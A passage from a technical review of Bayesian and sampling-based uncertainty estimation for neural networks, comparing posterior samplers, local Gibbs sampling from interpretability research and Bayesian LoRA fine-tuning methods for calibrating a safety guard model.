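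With both changes, the researchers sampled networks far larger than those Izmailov and colleagues had sampled. The table compares pSMILE with deep ensembles and two other samplers on a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights (CIFAR-10, eight chains) and a vision transformer with 22 million (Imagenette, a set of ordinary photographs, four chains). The Brier score here is the sum of the squared errors over all classes.

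| Network | Method | Accuracy | NLL of the model average | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Deep ensemble | 90.0% | 0.303 | 0.155 |
| ResNet-18 | SGLD with momentum, adaptive steps | 91.0% | 0.291 | 0.139 |
| ResNet-18 | SGLD with cyclical steps | 91.4% | 0.258 | 0.126 |
| ResNet-18 | pSMILE | 91.4% | 0.260 | 0.126 |
| Vision transformer | Deep ensemble | 76.9% | 0.986 | 0.337 |
| Vision transformer | SGLD with momentum, adaptive steps | 75.8% | 0.784 | 0.344 |
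| Vision transformer | SGLD with cyclical steps | 76.4% | 0.782 | 0.333 |
| Vision transformer | pSMILE | 77.3% | 0.771 | 0.311 |

On the ResNet-18, pSMILE and cyclical SGLD perform equally well, and both beat the ensemble. One pSMILE chain there processes the equivalent of at most a few hundred passes through the data, and Sommer and colleagues recommend using about half as much computation for sampling as for the initial training. Sampling is therefore feasible with ordinary computing resources. The results still depend on the step size. On the vision transformer, the best step size, 0.15, gave the result in the table, while 0.20 gave an NLL of 1.06, which is worse than the deep ensemble's.

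They also sampled a small language model with 10.8 million weights, trained to predict the next character in modernised Shakespeare. A single network had a perplexity (the effective number of characters it was choosing between) of about 5.0. Averaging four networks lowered this to about 4.45, and pSMILE lowered it to 4.30. SGLD with momentum reached 4.26 at its best step size, but failed completely at a step size ten times larger. Most of the gain therefore came from using four networks rather than from sampling around each one.

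None of these scores measures calibration alone, and Sommer and colleagues caution that a high log-likelihood doesn't imply faithful samples from the posterior. Nobody has run HMC on a network of 22 million weights to check whether the samples are faithful.

### From small networks to deployed ones

A ResNet-20 has roughly 270,000 weights. The guard model Qwen3Guard, with 8 billion, is about 30,000 times larger, and even the vision transformer is more than 300 times smaller than Qwen3Guard. Some findings carry over to larger models better than others. One careful counterexample refutes a general claim, so the CIFAR-10 results are enough to reject the claims that good posterior samples are automatically well calibrated and that methods closer to the posterior are always better calibrated. A sampler that gets a ten-dimensional Gaussian wrong is also suspect on a billion weights.

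The encouraging findings are less likely to carry over to deployed models. Good mixing in a ResNet-20 doesn't imply good mixing in a language model, and the agreement between HMC and deep ensembles may grow or shrink with model size. The standard test sets also have balanced classes and carefully checked labels, whereas in a guard's traffic the dangerous messages are rare and annotators disagree about them.

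The prior may matter more in deployed models than it did for CIFAR-10. Izmailov and colleagues found that most weights in their networks had nearly the same spread under the posterior as under the prior. In the IMDB network, which had far more weights than training examples, the prior term dominated the posterior density. Fine-tuned language models have even more weights per training example. If the data constrain few of those weights, much of the disagreement among samples will reflect a prior that engineers chose for convenience. Fine-tuning also starts from weights shaped by earlier training on a huge body of text, and none of these experiments includes anything comparable in the prior.

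A near-exact reference for a guard model is just about conceivable, since a rank-8 LoRA correction of one matrix has fewer trainable parameters than the ResNet-20. But every gradient would require a pass through the whole language model. With 10,000 training messages and 70,000 gradients per sample, the guard would have to process 700 million messages for a single draw from the posterior.

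## Sampling around a single trained model

A company that deploys a guard model has one set of weights, w*, and often can't afford to repeat the training run that produced it. Sampling the whole Gibbs distribution is infeasible for such a model, but a sampler can start at w* and collect nearby networks. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their answers, already do this with language models. An operator might hope to reuse their methods to estimate uncertainty.

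### A Gibbs distribution held near one network

The local Gibbs distribution is

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

L(w) is now the average loss over n training examples, so nL(w) is the total loss. β is the inverse temperature, 1/T. The last term penalizes the squared distance from the trained weights, and γ sets its strength. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this distribution to study one particular network.

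The penalty acts as a Gaussian prior with variance 1/γ, centred on w*. This is an odd prior, since w* itself came from the training data. The proof that the exact posterior is calibrated relies on the assumption that the true weights are drawn from the prior, and there is no reason to expect them to be drawn from a Gaussian centred on the point where training stopped.

The width of the distribution is partly the analyst's choice. If L rises as k/2 times the squared distance from w* in some direction, the variance in that direction is

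1/(nβk + γ)

With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100, a direction with curvature k = 10 has a variance of about 0.0001. A flat direction has k = 0, so its variance is 1/γ = 0.01 regardless of the number of training examples. The table shows the standard deviations for other values of γ.

| γ | Curved direction (k = 10) | Flat direction (k = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.01 |

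Suppose the guard gives the painkiller question a 0.03 probability of being unsafe, and its log-odds change by 20 for each unit of movement in the flat direction. At γ = 100, moving one standard deviation either way gives probabilities of 0.004 and 0.19. At γ = 10,000, it gives 0.025 and 0.036. An operator might escalate the question in the first case and not in the second, although the guard and its training data are the same.

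### Why networks have so many flat directions

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) contrasts regular models with singular ones. In a regular model, the usual case in classical statistics, the data constrain every parameter, and the posterior approaches a narrow bell curve as the data accumulate. A neural network is a singular model, with flat directions along which the weights can change without affecting the predictions. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes the posterior in such models.

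*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) lists many sources of flat directions. Some come from the architecture and hold for every input. For example, a ReLU unit passes on positive signals and outputs zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive constant can be offset by dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant, as with u and v in the two-weight network f(x) = uvx. Movement in these directions is harmless because the sampled networks all give the same answers.

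Other flat directions exist only because of the training data. If a ReLU unit never activates on any training example, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the training loss. If a user then sends an unusual message that activates the unit, the sampled networks will disagree about the message, which is what an operator wants from an uncertainty estimate. But the size of the disagreement depends on how far those weights can move, and only γ limits that.

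### The local learning coefficient

The main quantity that researchers estimate from local samples is the local learning coefficient, λ. The weights near w* whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a volume that shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks. If the data constrain all d weights, λ is d/2, and flat directions lower it. In the two-weight network, the low-loss weights near u = v = 1 form a strip along the curve of perfect fits. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2 rather than 1.

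The estimate of λ is nβ times the difference between the average loss of the samples and the loss at w*. When the loss is quadratic, each direction contributes

½ × nβk/(nβk + γ)

In the example with γ = 100, the curved direction contributes 0.495 and the flat one contributes nothing. The estimate is therefore roughly half the number of directions the data constrain.

This coefficient describes a whole network, or one component of it, and is the same for every query, so it can't indicate which answers are likely to be wrong. Its standard estimator also samples from a tempered version of the posterior rather than the posterior itself. The theorem behind the estimator, which Hitchcock and Hoogland restate, sets β in proportion to 1/ln n, and the usual choice is 1/ln n itself. With 5,475 examples, this gives a temperature of about 8.6, at which samples spread almost three times as far in steep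 directions as they would at T = 1.

Wang and Murfet (2026) explain in *Patterning* that among solutions with equal training loss, the posterior gives more weight to those with a lower coefficient λ. For large n, a difference of Δλ changes the odds by a factor of about n^Δλ, so with 40,000 training examples, a difference of 0.5 gives odds of roughly 200 to 1. Wang and Murfet call the idea that ordinary training always ends in the region the posterior favours a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

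One of their experiments illustrates how local sampling can miss other solutions that fit the training data equally well. They trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data that two different algorithms fit perfectly. One algorithm checks whether the brackets are properly nested, and the other checks only whether there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The string ")(" passes the second check but fails the first. Samples held close to a network that checks nesting would probably all reject this string, although the training data don't determine how to classify it. Networks trained from different random starts might classify it differently, because some might learn to count instead.

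### Susceptibilities and the loss kernel

A susceptibility measures how the average of some quantity over the local samples would respond to a small shift in the training data, for example towards legal text. Researchers can compute it without retraining. If the shift has size h, and ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old, the shift adds −nβhΔL to the exponent of the Gibbs distribution. The average of a quantity φ then changes at a rate of −nβ Cov(φ, ΔL), where Cov is the covariance over the original samples. Dividing by nβ gives the susceptibility:

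χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Baker and colleagues usually take φ to be the rise in loss when only one component moves, such as an attention head (a part of a transformer that carries information between positions in the text). They also compute χ for single tokens, the units of text the model predicts. After they subtract each component's average, a negative value suggests that the component helps predict the token, and a positive value suggests that it hinders the prediction. In a language model with 3 million weights, this analysis separated the heads that continue repeated text from those that track common phrases.

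These scores indicate which part of the network handles a token, not whether the prediction is right. Baker and colleagues report that they correlate very little with the loss on each token. This is encouraging for interpretability, because it means the scores contain information that the loss does not, but it also means they are unlikely to give an operator a good way to detect errors.

The loss kernel comes closer to an uncertainty estimate. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, define it for two examples z and z′ as the covariance of their losses over the local samples:

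K(z, z′) = Cov(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w))

The kernel's value for two examples is large if the same changes in the weights raise the loss on both. Computing the kernel for 10,000 photographs and the image classifier Inception-v1 took three hours on four GPUs. Photographs with strongly correlated losses tended to look alike or to show related things, such as different breeds of dog.

For a single example, K(z, z) is the variance of its loss across the sampled networks, so it measures a kind of disagreement. To use it on a new message, an operator would need the correct label or would have to compute a variance for each possible label. The variance is not a probability, and, like mutual information, it is zero when all the sampled guards give the same wrong probability. Adam and colleagues show that the sum of the variances over the training set is related to the average error on new data, but this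 relationship doesn't give the error rate for messages with a particular variance. They also warn that their results depend on γ.

### Testing local samplers against a known coefficient

All three quantities depend on samples that come from the local Gibbs distribution. Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark to test this, using deep linear networks, for which λ is known exactly. They started a sampler at an optimal set of weights, estimated λ from its samples and compared the estimate with the true value. The largest networks had about 100 million weights.

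Like the two-weight network, these networks violate the usual conditions for convergence. With N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so for two or more layers the gradient grows faster than linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a proof that Langevin dynamics with a fixed step size and no accept-or-reject step diverges when the gradient grows this fast. Yet every sampler they tried gave accurate estimates on average at some step size, and they describe explaining this success as an open theoretical problem.

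SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which adapts the step size for each weight to the recent size of its gradients, was the most reliable of the five samplers. Plain SGLD was accurate only at step sizes where a large fraction of its runs also broke down numerically. Preconditioning also made failures easier to notice. In a small language model, the RMSProp version returned invalid numbers when the steps were too large, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates. This matters for a guard model because nobody knows its true coefficient, so an estimate can't be checked against it.

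A good score on the benchmark is limited evidence that a sampler estimates uncertainty well. An estimate of λ adds up contributions from all directions, so a sampler can spread too far in some and not far enough in others and still get the total right. Completely flat directions contribute nothing, however far the samples move in them, so the benchmark hardly tests the directions that matter most for disagreement on unfamiliar queries. Hitchcock and Hoogland also caution that deep linear networks don't show the full range of flat directions possible in other models.

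### A billion weights that do not stay local

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, measured how far SGLD samples move in a larger model, using Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, and a synthetic task of supplying the correct closing bracket. They counted a sample as local if it nearly preserved the model's predictions and no weight matrix had moved by more than half the typical size of its weights.

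They ran 48 chains of 160 steps each, two for each combination of four training checkpoints and six sets of weights to move (the full model and each of five components). The table shows the main results, including a sweep with the researchers' own settings and a control with a very large γ. Movement is the median distance per weight, relative to the typical size of a weight. The last column is the loss on closing brackets when all the weights of the final checkpoint could move. Before sampling, this loss was 1.38.

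| Settings | γ | Movement | Chains that ended in the local region | Full-model loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, smaller steps, nβ = 636 | 100 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Standard, larger steps, nβ = 636 | 100 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Researchers' sweep, nβ = 1.77 | 0.012 to 0.1 | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Strong penalty | 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

Under the standard settings, the weights moved by several times their typical size, and no chain preserved the model's predictions. Raising nβ to 1,700 left the distances unchanged, so the noise rather than the data determined the distances. The sweep did even worse, with a loss close to 10.83, the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability.

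The movement was also more than twice as large with the larger steps as with the smaller ones, which shows that the chains had not settled. With the smaller steps, the pull towards w* takes about 2,000 updates to have its full effect, many more than the 160 in the experiment.

At γ = 100, the target distribution is far too wide for this model, so longer runs would not have made the samples local. The standard deviation in a flat direction is 1/√γ, which is a hundred times as large at γ = 100 as at γ = 1,000,000. The stronger penalty allowed weights to move by 0.08 times the typical weight size, so the weaker one should eventually allow about 8 times. A better sampler would only reach that width more reliably.

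A larger γ creates a different problem, because the penalty can overwhelm the data. Ji and colleagues calculate that holding the movement to 0.05 times the size of a typical weight requires a γ of about 700,000. At nβ = 636, the data would then outweigh the penalty only in directions with a curvature above about 1,100. They found that the loss gradient becomes negligible at this strength, so the chain samples from the penalty alone. Disagreement among such networks would show how sensitive each answer is to random changes in the weights, but almost nothing about what the training data left undetermined.

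The estimates of λ also failed. λ can't be negative at a minimum of the loss, but the estimates were negative in 21 to 24 of the 24 conditions, depending on the settings. Pythia-1B was trained on general text, so its weights are not at a minimum of the loss on brackets. The chains partly fine-tuned the model on the bracket data, which is why the full-model loss could fall from 1.38 to 0.81. The same could happen to an operator who sampled around a general-purpose model using a small safety dataset. The samples would then describe newly fine-tuned models rather than uncertainty about the deployed one.

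Ji and colleagues therefore replaced the training loss with the difference between each sampled network's predictions and those of the original model, which makes w* an exact minimum. They also rejected samples that left the local region. This suited their purpose of comparing each component's geometry with the effect of disabling it. The two rankings of the 144 components agreed fairly well on synthetic brackets (a rank correlation of 0.64) but poorly on brackets in natural text (0.16). For uncertainty estimation, the new loss has the drawback of favouring networks that reproduce the deployed model's answers on the measured inputs, including its mistakes.

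They also tested seven components with a much more careful sampler, using an accept-or-reject step, exact gradients and four chains for each setting. When the inverse temperature was at most 10,000 and the penalty kept movement to at most 0.15 times the size of a typical weight, the chains passed the convergence checks, but the samples were almost indistinguishable from draws from the penalty alone. This range includes T = 1, since the task had 5,475 scored predictions. At 100,000 and above, where the data should have narrowed the distribution, the chains failed the checks. Very close to w*, the loss was almost exactly quadratic, so a Gaussian computed from the curvature would work as well there as a sampler.

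These results come from one model and one artificial task, and other models may behave better with the same settings. But they show that including a penalty in the formula doesn't guarantee that the samples stay close to the trained weights. Analysts should at least report how far the samples moved and how much the predictions changed on ordinary queries.

### The experiment that would test calibration

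To turn local samples into uncertainty estimates for a guard model, researchers would need labelled messages from outside the training set. They could use some of these messages to choose γ and the temperature, for instance by minimizing the NLL of the model average. They would use the rest to measure the ECE of the model average, the AUROC of mutual information for detecting errors, and the error at each answer rate. The test messages should include some that differ from the training data, because the flat directions matter most for those messages.

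The comparison needs a control that replaces the local Gibbs samples with random weight changes of the same average size, in addition to the usual baselines of a single guard with temperature scaling and a small deep ensemble. If the random changes detect errors equally well, the loss term in the Gibbs distribution does not improve error detection. Ji and colleagues ran a similar control for movement, removing the loss gradient while keeping the same random noise, but they compared predictions and losses, not error detection.

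The interpretability studies described here did not run the full experiment. Hitchcock and Hoogland deliberately tested geometry rather than predictions, and Adam and colleagues mention detecting unusual inputs only as a possible application. The MILE experiments measured calibration on smaller networks, using chains that started from trained networks but had no quadratic penalty to keep them nearby. For language models, the closest tests sample LoRA weights during fine-tuning, where there are fewer weights and the labels come from the task the model will perform.

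## Experiments on fine-tuned language models

Companies that need a guard model usually fine-tune a pretrained language model on labelled messages. LoRA does this by training a small correction to the weights, called an adapter. An adapter has only a few million numbers, so engineers can produce several and average their predictions. Researchers have tried this on models with up to 30 billion weights. Fine-tuning tends to make a model overconfident, and most ways of averaging over adapters reduce the problem. Temperature scaling also reduces it and needs only one adapter and one constant. The experiments don't clearly show that sampling adapters does better.

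### What stays fixed

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compare nine fine-tuning methods under the same conditions. They attach rank-8 adapters to two matrices in every attention layer and to the output layer, and freeze everything else. Every sampled model therefore has the same pretrained weights, W₀. If W₀ is uncertain too, the variance of a prediction f has two parts:

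Var(f) = average of Var(f | W₀) + variance of Mean(f | W₀)

Sampling adapters estimates Var(f | W₀) only for the company's W₀. It doesn't measure how much predictions would differ if the developer had pretrained the model on different text or from a different random start. Suppose the pretraining text repeated a myth that a certain painkiller is harmless at any dose, and none of the fine-tuning messages mentions that drug. All ten sampled guards will then probably rate a question about it as safe, with little disagreement.

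On popular benchmarks, uncertainty about the base model's weights may well be larger than uncertainty about the adapter. Samplawski and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, answered about 91% of difficult science questions correctly both before and after fine-tuning, so the adapter probably has little effect on which questions it gets wrong. Uncertainty about the adapter matters more on Winogrande, a common-sense test with two choices per question, where fine-tuning on 640 examples raised accuracy from 51% to 76%.

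### Ways to get a spread of adapters

An ensemble consists of several adapters trained from different random seeds. Monte Carlo dropout trains one adapter and randomly drops some of its input (10% in the benchmark) during both training and prediction, so repeated passes give different answers.

Laplace-LoRA fits a Gaussian around the weights of a trained adapter. Its covariance is (F + λI)⁻¹, where F estimates the curvature of the loss and λ is the strength of a Gaussian prior. The method treats the model's scores as linear in the adapter weights, so the spread in weights directly gives a spread in scores.

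BLoB learns a mean and variance for each entry of the matrix A during training, keeps a single value for each entry of B, and penalizes distance from a Gaussian prior. ScalaBL places a short list of random numbers between B and A, one for each unit of rank. At rank 8, ScalaBL needs eight variances per matrix, while BLoB needs about 33,000 for a matrix with 4,096 inputs. Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) adds noise to a finished adapter and searches for the largest amount of noise that leaves the loss on the training data almost unchanged.

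All of these methods replace the posterior with something simpler, except Langevin sampling, which at least in principle samples from the Gibbs distribution itself.

### Robust Langevin sampling on two question sets

The October 2026 study by Sahin and colleagues is the most direct test of Langevin sampling on language models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on OpenBookQA, a set of four-choice science questions with 4,957 training and 500 test examples. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a version that accepts images, on yes-or-no questions about medical scans from the SLAKE dataset, with 1,681 training and about 350 test examples.

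At each step, the robust sampler combines the gradients of four training examples into its clipped estimate, makes an AdamW update and adds Gaussian noise. Each run yields one adapter after 5,000 steps. Results in the table are averages over four seeds, and methods that use several predictions per question use ten.

| Method | OpenBookQA accuracy | NLL | ECE | SLAKE accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
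| One adapter | 91.4% | 0.617 | 0.070 | 89.2% | 1.070 | 0.103 |
| Temperature scaling | 91.4% | 0.293 | 0.031 | 89.2% | 0.278 | 0.036 |
| Dropout | 91.3% | 0.545 | 0.066 | 89.4% | 0.832 | 0.098 |
| Ensemble of ten | 91.6% | 0.459 | 0.058 | 90.0% | 0.660 | 0.084 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 91.9% | 0.317 | 0.093 | 89.4% | 0.283 | 0.066 |
| BLoB | 90.8% | 0.299 | 0.028 | 88.9% | 0.242 | 0.021 |
| ScalaBL | 90.9% | 0.285 | 0.035 | 89.2% | 0.254 | 0.035 |
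| TFB | 91.1% | 0.441 | 0.049 | 89.2% | 0.701 | 0.090 |
| Plain Langevin | 86.7% | 0.370 | 0.045 | 89.9% | 0.289 | 0.059 |
| Robust Langevin | 92.1% | 0.264 | 0.030 | 90.6% | 0.254 | 0.051 |

Plain Langevin sampling improved calibration on OpenBookQA but lost almost five percentage points of accuracy. The robust version avoided that loss and had better NLL and Brier scores than temperature scaling on both datasets (Brier scores of 0.125 against 0.138, and 0.151 against 0.167). Its ECE matched that of temperature scaling on OpenBookQA, but on SLAKE it was worse than that of temperature scaling, BLoB and ScalaBL.

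The test sets are too small to settle the closest comparisons. The accuracy gain over one adapter on OpenBookQA amounts to about three questions out of 500. Differences in ECE of a few thousandths are even weaker evidence. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 400 of the 500 questions with 98% confidence and spreads the other 100 evenly over ten lower-confidence bins. Chance alone would give it a measured ECE of nearly 0.03, about the same as the best scores in the table. Repeating the training with more seeds doesn't remove this error, because every run answers the same questions.

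For Qwen3-4B on OpenBookQA, Samplawski and colleagues reported an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.028 for ScalaBL, 0.034 for BLoB and 0.039 for temperature scaling. When Sahin and colleagues reran these methods with the same benchmark code, ScalaBL went from best of the three to worst.

### How much the added noise contributes

The noise in the robust sampler is tiny. Its standard deviation at each step is c√(2η), where η is the learning rate and c is a factor the researchers chose on validation data. For OpenBookQA, c was 0.000003. At the peak learning rate of 0.0001, the noise moves each weight by about 0.00000004 per step, while an AdamW step can be as large as the learning rate. Even if nothing pulled the weights back, the noise from all 5,000 steps would add up to about 0.000002 per weight, or a fiftieth of one full AdamW step. For SLAKE, c was a hundred times larger, so the total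 would be about two full steps.

If the updates were plain gradient descent on the average loss over n examples, c would correspond to a temperature of nc² on the total loss. That is about 0.00000004 for OpenBookQA and 0.00015 for SLAKE, whereas the Bayesian posterior requires 1. At these temperatures, the sampler would hardly spread around a minimum. It also omits a prior because adding one made no meaningful difference, but without a penalty the Gibbs distribution over B and A doesn't exist. Even with a penalty, the convergence theorem wouldn't cover this procedure, because AdamW rescales the gradient but not the noise.

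The differences among the ten adapters must therefore come mostly from another source, at least on OpenBookQA. Sahin and colleagues obtained each adapter from an independent run, so the procedure is close to an ordinary ensemble with an unusual way of computing gradients. The ordinary ensemble had an ECE of 0.058 on OpenBookQA, so averaging ten runs doesn't explain the robust sampler's 0.030 either. The remaining possible explanations are the gradient estimate and the training settings. Clipping limits the influence of the few training questions with very large gradients, which may change how confident the model becomes, but this is a guess. Separating the causes would require the same runs without noise and the score of a single adapter, and Sahin and colleagues report neither. They also don't include an ensemble with temperature scaling, the natural comparison for a method that trains ten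 adapters and tunes two settings on validation data.

The comparison with plain Langevin sampling doesn't isolate the robust gradient, because the plain version also used a fixed step size instead of AdamW.

The evidence for heavy-tailed gradient noise, which motivated the robust estimate, is weaker than it looks. The researchers took five points along a training run, divided the OpenBookQA training set into 1,239 batches of four, and measured how far each batch's gradient was from the full gradient. The histograms resembled a fitted distribution with infinite variance. But the fitting procedure allowed only distributions with infinite variance, and halfway through training the best fit was at the edge of the allowed range. The actual variance at any fixed weights is finite because the training set is finite. The errors also grew with distance from the final adapter, but the most distant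 checkpoints came from the first few updates, so the effect of distance is hard to separate from the effect of how little the model had learned.

### Small training sets

The benchmark gives better evidence for learning a distribution over adapters. Samplawski and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on four sizes of the Winogrande training set and tested it on 1,267 questions. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE).

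| Training examples | One adapter | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB | ScalaBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.264 | 0.132 | 0.252 | 0.177 | 0.126 | 0.152 |
| 640 | 0.227 | 0.126 | 0.198 | 0.189 | 0.108 | 0.125 |
| 2,558 | 0.170 | 0.103 | 0.119 | 0.099 | 0.066 | 0.041 |
| 10,234 | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.052 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.023 |

With 2,558 examples, the gap between temperature scaling and ScalaBL is much too large to be due to chance. A single adapter alone catches up as the training set grows. With 10,234 examples, it was also more accurate than ScalaBL (85.9% against 82.5%). The ensemble did poorly on the small training sets, presumably because all ten adapters became overconfident in the same way.

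Temperature scaling may have had an unfair disadvantage here. Its constant came from 30,164 validation questions, and those questions came from a part of the dataset that only the largest training set contains. With so many questions from the same source as the test set, scaling could hardly have made the test NLL worse. Yet with 10,234 training examples it did so at all five model sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, which suggests that the validation and test questions differ. One can read this as a flaw in the comparison or as a warning about temperature scaling, since an operator's validation messages may not match live traffic either. (An operator who had 30,164 labelled questions would also have trained on most of them.)

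The benchmark also tests mutual information by letting each method choose its own training data. The model starts with ten labelled examples of matching a formula to a graph, and in each round it adds the ten it is most uncertain about from a random sample of a thousand. Nearly all the Bayesian methods, which selected examples by mutual information, reached a better NLL than the single adapter, which selected them by the entropy of its prediction. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the choice of examples helped, because the training methods also differed and Bayesian methods do better on small training sets however one selects the examples.

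Samplawski and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling is probably more straightforward for someone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier. They consider the case for Bayesian methods strongest when the pretrained model contains little relevant information and labelled data are scarce. Those conditions could apply to a guard model for a new kind of misuse.

### Bayesian-LoRA

In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) propose a more flexible distribution. For each adapted layer, they draw two small random matrices, one for A and one for B, and pass each through a learned transformation so that its distribution need not be Gaussian. They then expand each matrix to full size with a fixed pair of projections and add further Gaussian noise. If each small matrix can take only one value and the noise is zero, the method reduces to ordinary LoRA.

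On Llama-2-7B, an older model with 7 billion weights, the largest reported reduction in ECE is 84%, from 0.308 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.049 with Bayesian-LoRA on the small Winogrande set. Temperature scaling reached 0.128 on the same set. Across six question sets, Bayesian-LoRA had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on four and a higher one on two. On the hard science questions, for example, its ECE was 0.092, compared with 0.046 for temperature scaling.

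The best ECE result also comes with an oddly high NLL. On the small Winogrande set, Bayesian-LoRA had an NLL of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for temperature scaling and 0.63 for BLoB. Assigning a probability of 0.5 to each answer of every two-choice question gives 0.69, and a nearly calibrated model that is right 71% of the time should easily do better. A few extremely confident errors could explain both the low ECE and the high NLL, and these would be the worst kind of error for a guard model.

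Lin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the correct answer slightly below 1. With a smoothing factor of 0.1 and four choices, the target is 0.925. This discourages extreme confidence without any distribution over weights, so it may account for some of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning.

### Tests on shifted data

Sahin and colleagues tested only on questions from the same datasets as the training questions. The other two studies also trained on OpenBookQA and tested on school and university subjects from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. The table shows the ECE, averaged over five subjects for Qwen3-4B and four for Llama-2-7B. Because the subjects differ, the two models' values aren't comparable.

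| Method | Qwen3-4B, OpenBookQA | Qwen3-4B, MMLU | Llama-2-7B, OpenBookQA | Llama-2-7B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 0.073 | 0.257 | 0.098 | 0.355 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.039 | 0.116 | 0.072 | 0.182 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.062 | 0.232 | not tested | not tested |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.087 | 0.120 | 0.035 | 0.172 |
| BLoB | 0.034 | 0.148 | 0.038 | 0.192 |
| ScalaBL | 0.028 | 0.116 | not tested | not tested |
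| Bayesian-LoRA | not tested | not tested | 0.057 | 0.152 |

Every method was much less well calibrated on unfamiliar exam questions. On Qwen3-4B, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than BLoB in all five subjects, although its temperature was set using OpenBookQA questions. Bayesian-LoRA had the best average on Llama-2-7B, but it was worse than temperature scaling on engineering (0.204 against 0.161), and the scores for temperature scaling varied a lot between seeds. These results don't support the common expectation that a distribution over weights handles shift much better than a rescaled single model. The distribution covers only the adapter's weights, and unfamiliar exam questions mostly test what the model learned in pretraining.

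The results were different when the shift changed only how the problem looked. Samplawski and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B to evaluate logical formulas, then tested it on the same kind of problem drawn as circuit diagrams in text characters. The single adapter's accuracy fell from about 85% to 62%, and its ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.126. Temperature scaling barely reduced the ECE (0.123), and an ensemble's was higher (0.135), but BLoB's was 0.079 and TFB's was 0.033. TFB had been the worst-calibrated method on the original formulas, with an ECE of 0.069. If it was underconfident there, the harder diagrams may have lowered its accuracy to match its confidence.

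Another test added visual noise to the SLAKE scans. At the highest noise level, the single adapter remained confident in its wrong answers. BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA were much less confident in theirs, and temperature scaling was again competitive with these methods.

### Memory and inference time

Extra adapters take up little space. Lin and colleagues' adapter for Llama-2-7B has 4.48 million weights, so ten add less than 1% to the size of the model. The main drawback is speed, because each sampled adapter normally needs its own pass through the whole language model. Samplawski and colleagues ran ten passes one after another, which kept peak memory about the same as for one adapter but made inference much slower. Laplace-LoRA doesn't need ten passes, but it used far more memory than the other methods on large models.

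The table gives costs that Lin and colleagues measured on Winogrande, as multiples of the cost of one adapter.

| Method | Training time | Inference time |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three | 3 | 3 |
| Dropout, four passes | 4 | 4 |
| BLoB, four samples | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, two samples | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, four samples | 1.2 | 2.8 |

Once someone has labelled a validation set, temperature scaling adds almost no compute to training or to each query. The robust Langevin sampler needs ten full training runs and ten passes per query, the same as an ensemble of ten. A typical training run in the benchmark took only 5 to 20 minutes on one graphics processor, so for a guard that screens every message, the repeated passes use more compute than the training.

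### From multiple choice to open-ended answers

Most of these tests resemble a guard model's task. In both, the model reads a query once and assigns probabilities to a short list of labels, so one can average those probabilities and check them against the correct label. SLAKE has two labels, like a guard model's "safe" and "unsafe".

A chatbot writes free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of answers, so it can state the same dangerous dose in many wordings. The probability of one exact wording can be tiny even if the model gives the number itself a probability near 1. To estimate the probability that the answer is right, an engineer would have to add up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning, or sample many answers and check which ones agree.

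Averaging over adapters also becomes more complicated when an answer has more than one token. Suppose one sampled model gives each token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.9, and another gives each 0.1. The correct average for the whole answer is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, but averaging the models separately at each token gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. To get 0.41 token by token, one has to raise the first model's weight from 0.5 to 0.9 after the first token, because it predicted that token better.

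Lin and colleagues also tested Bayesian-LoRA on two tasks other than multiple choice. On Wikipedia text, it lowered the NLL per token from 1.75 to 1.66 and the ECE from 0.0148 to 0.0141. On competition mathematics, using Qwen2.5-14B, it reduced the ECE of the model's written reasoning from 0.122 to 0.058, compared with 0.107 for temperature scaling and 0.071 for Laplace-LoRA. Final-answer accuracy rose only from 49.8% to 51.1%. Good calibration on the reasoning text means the model predicts the next token of a solution with suitable confidence. An operator deciding whether to show an answer to a user would need the probability that the answer is correct, which this calibration doesn't provide.

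## Experiments under distribution shift

For shifted data, the LoRA studies used exam questions that differed from the training questions in topic, wording and difficulty at once. It helps to separate three kinds of change, because an operator wants a different response to each.

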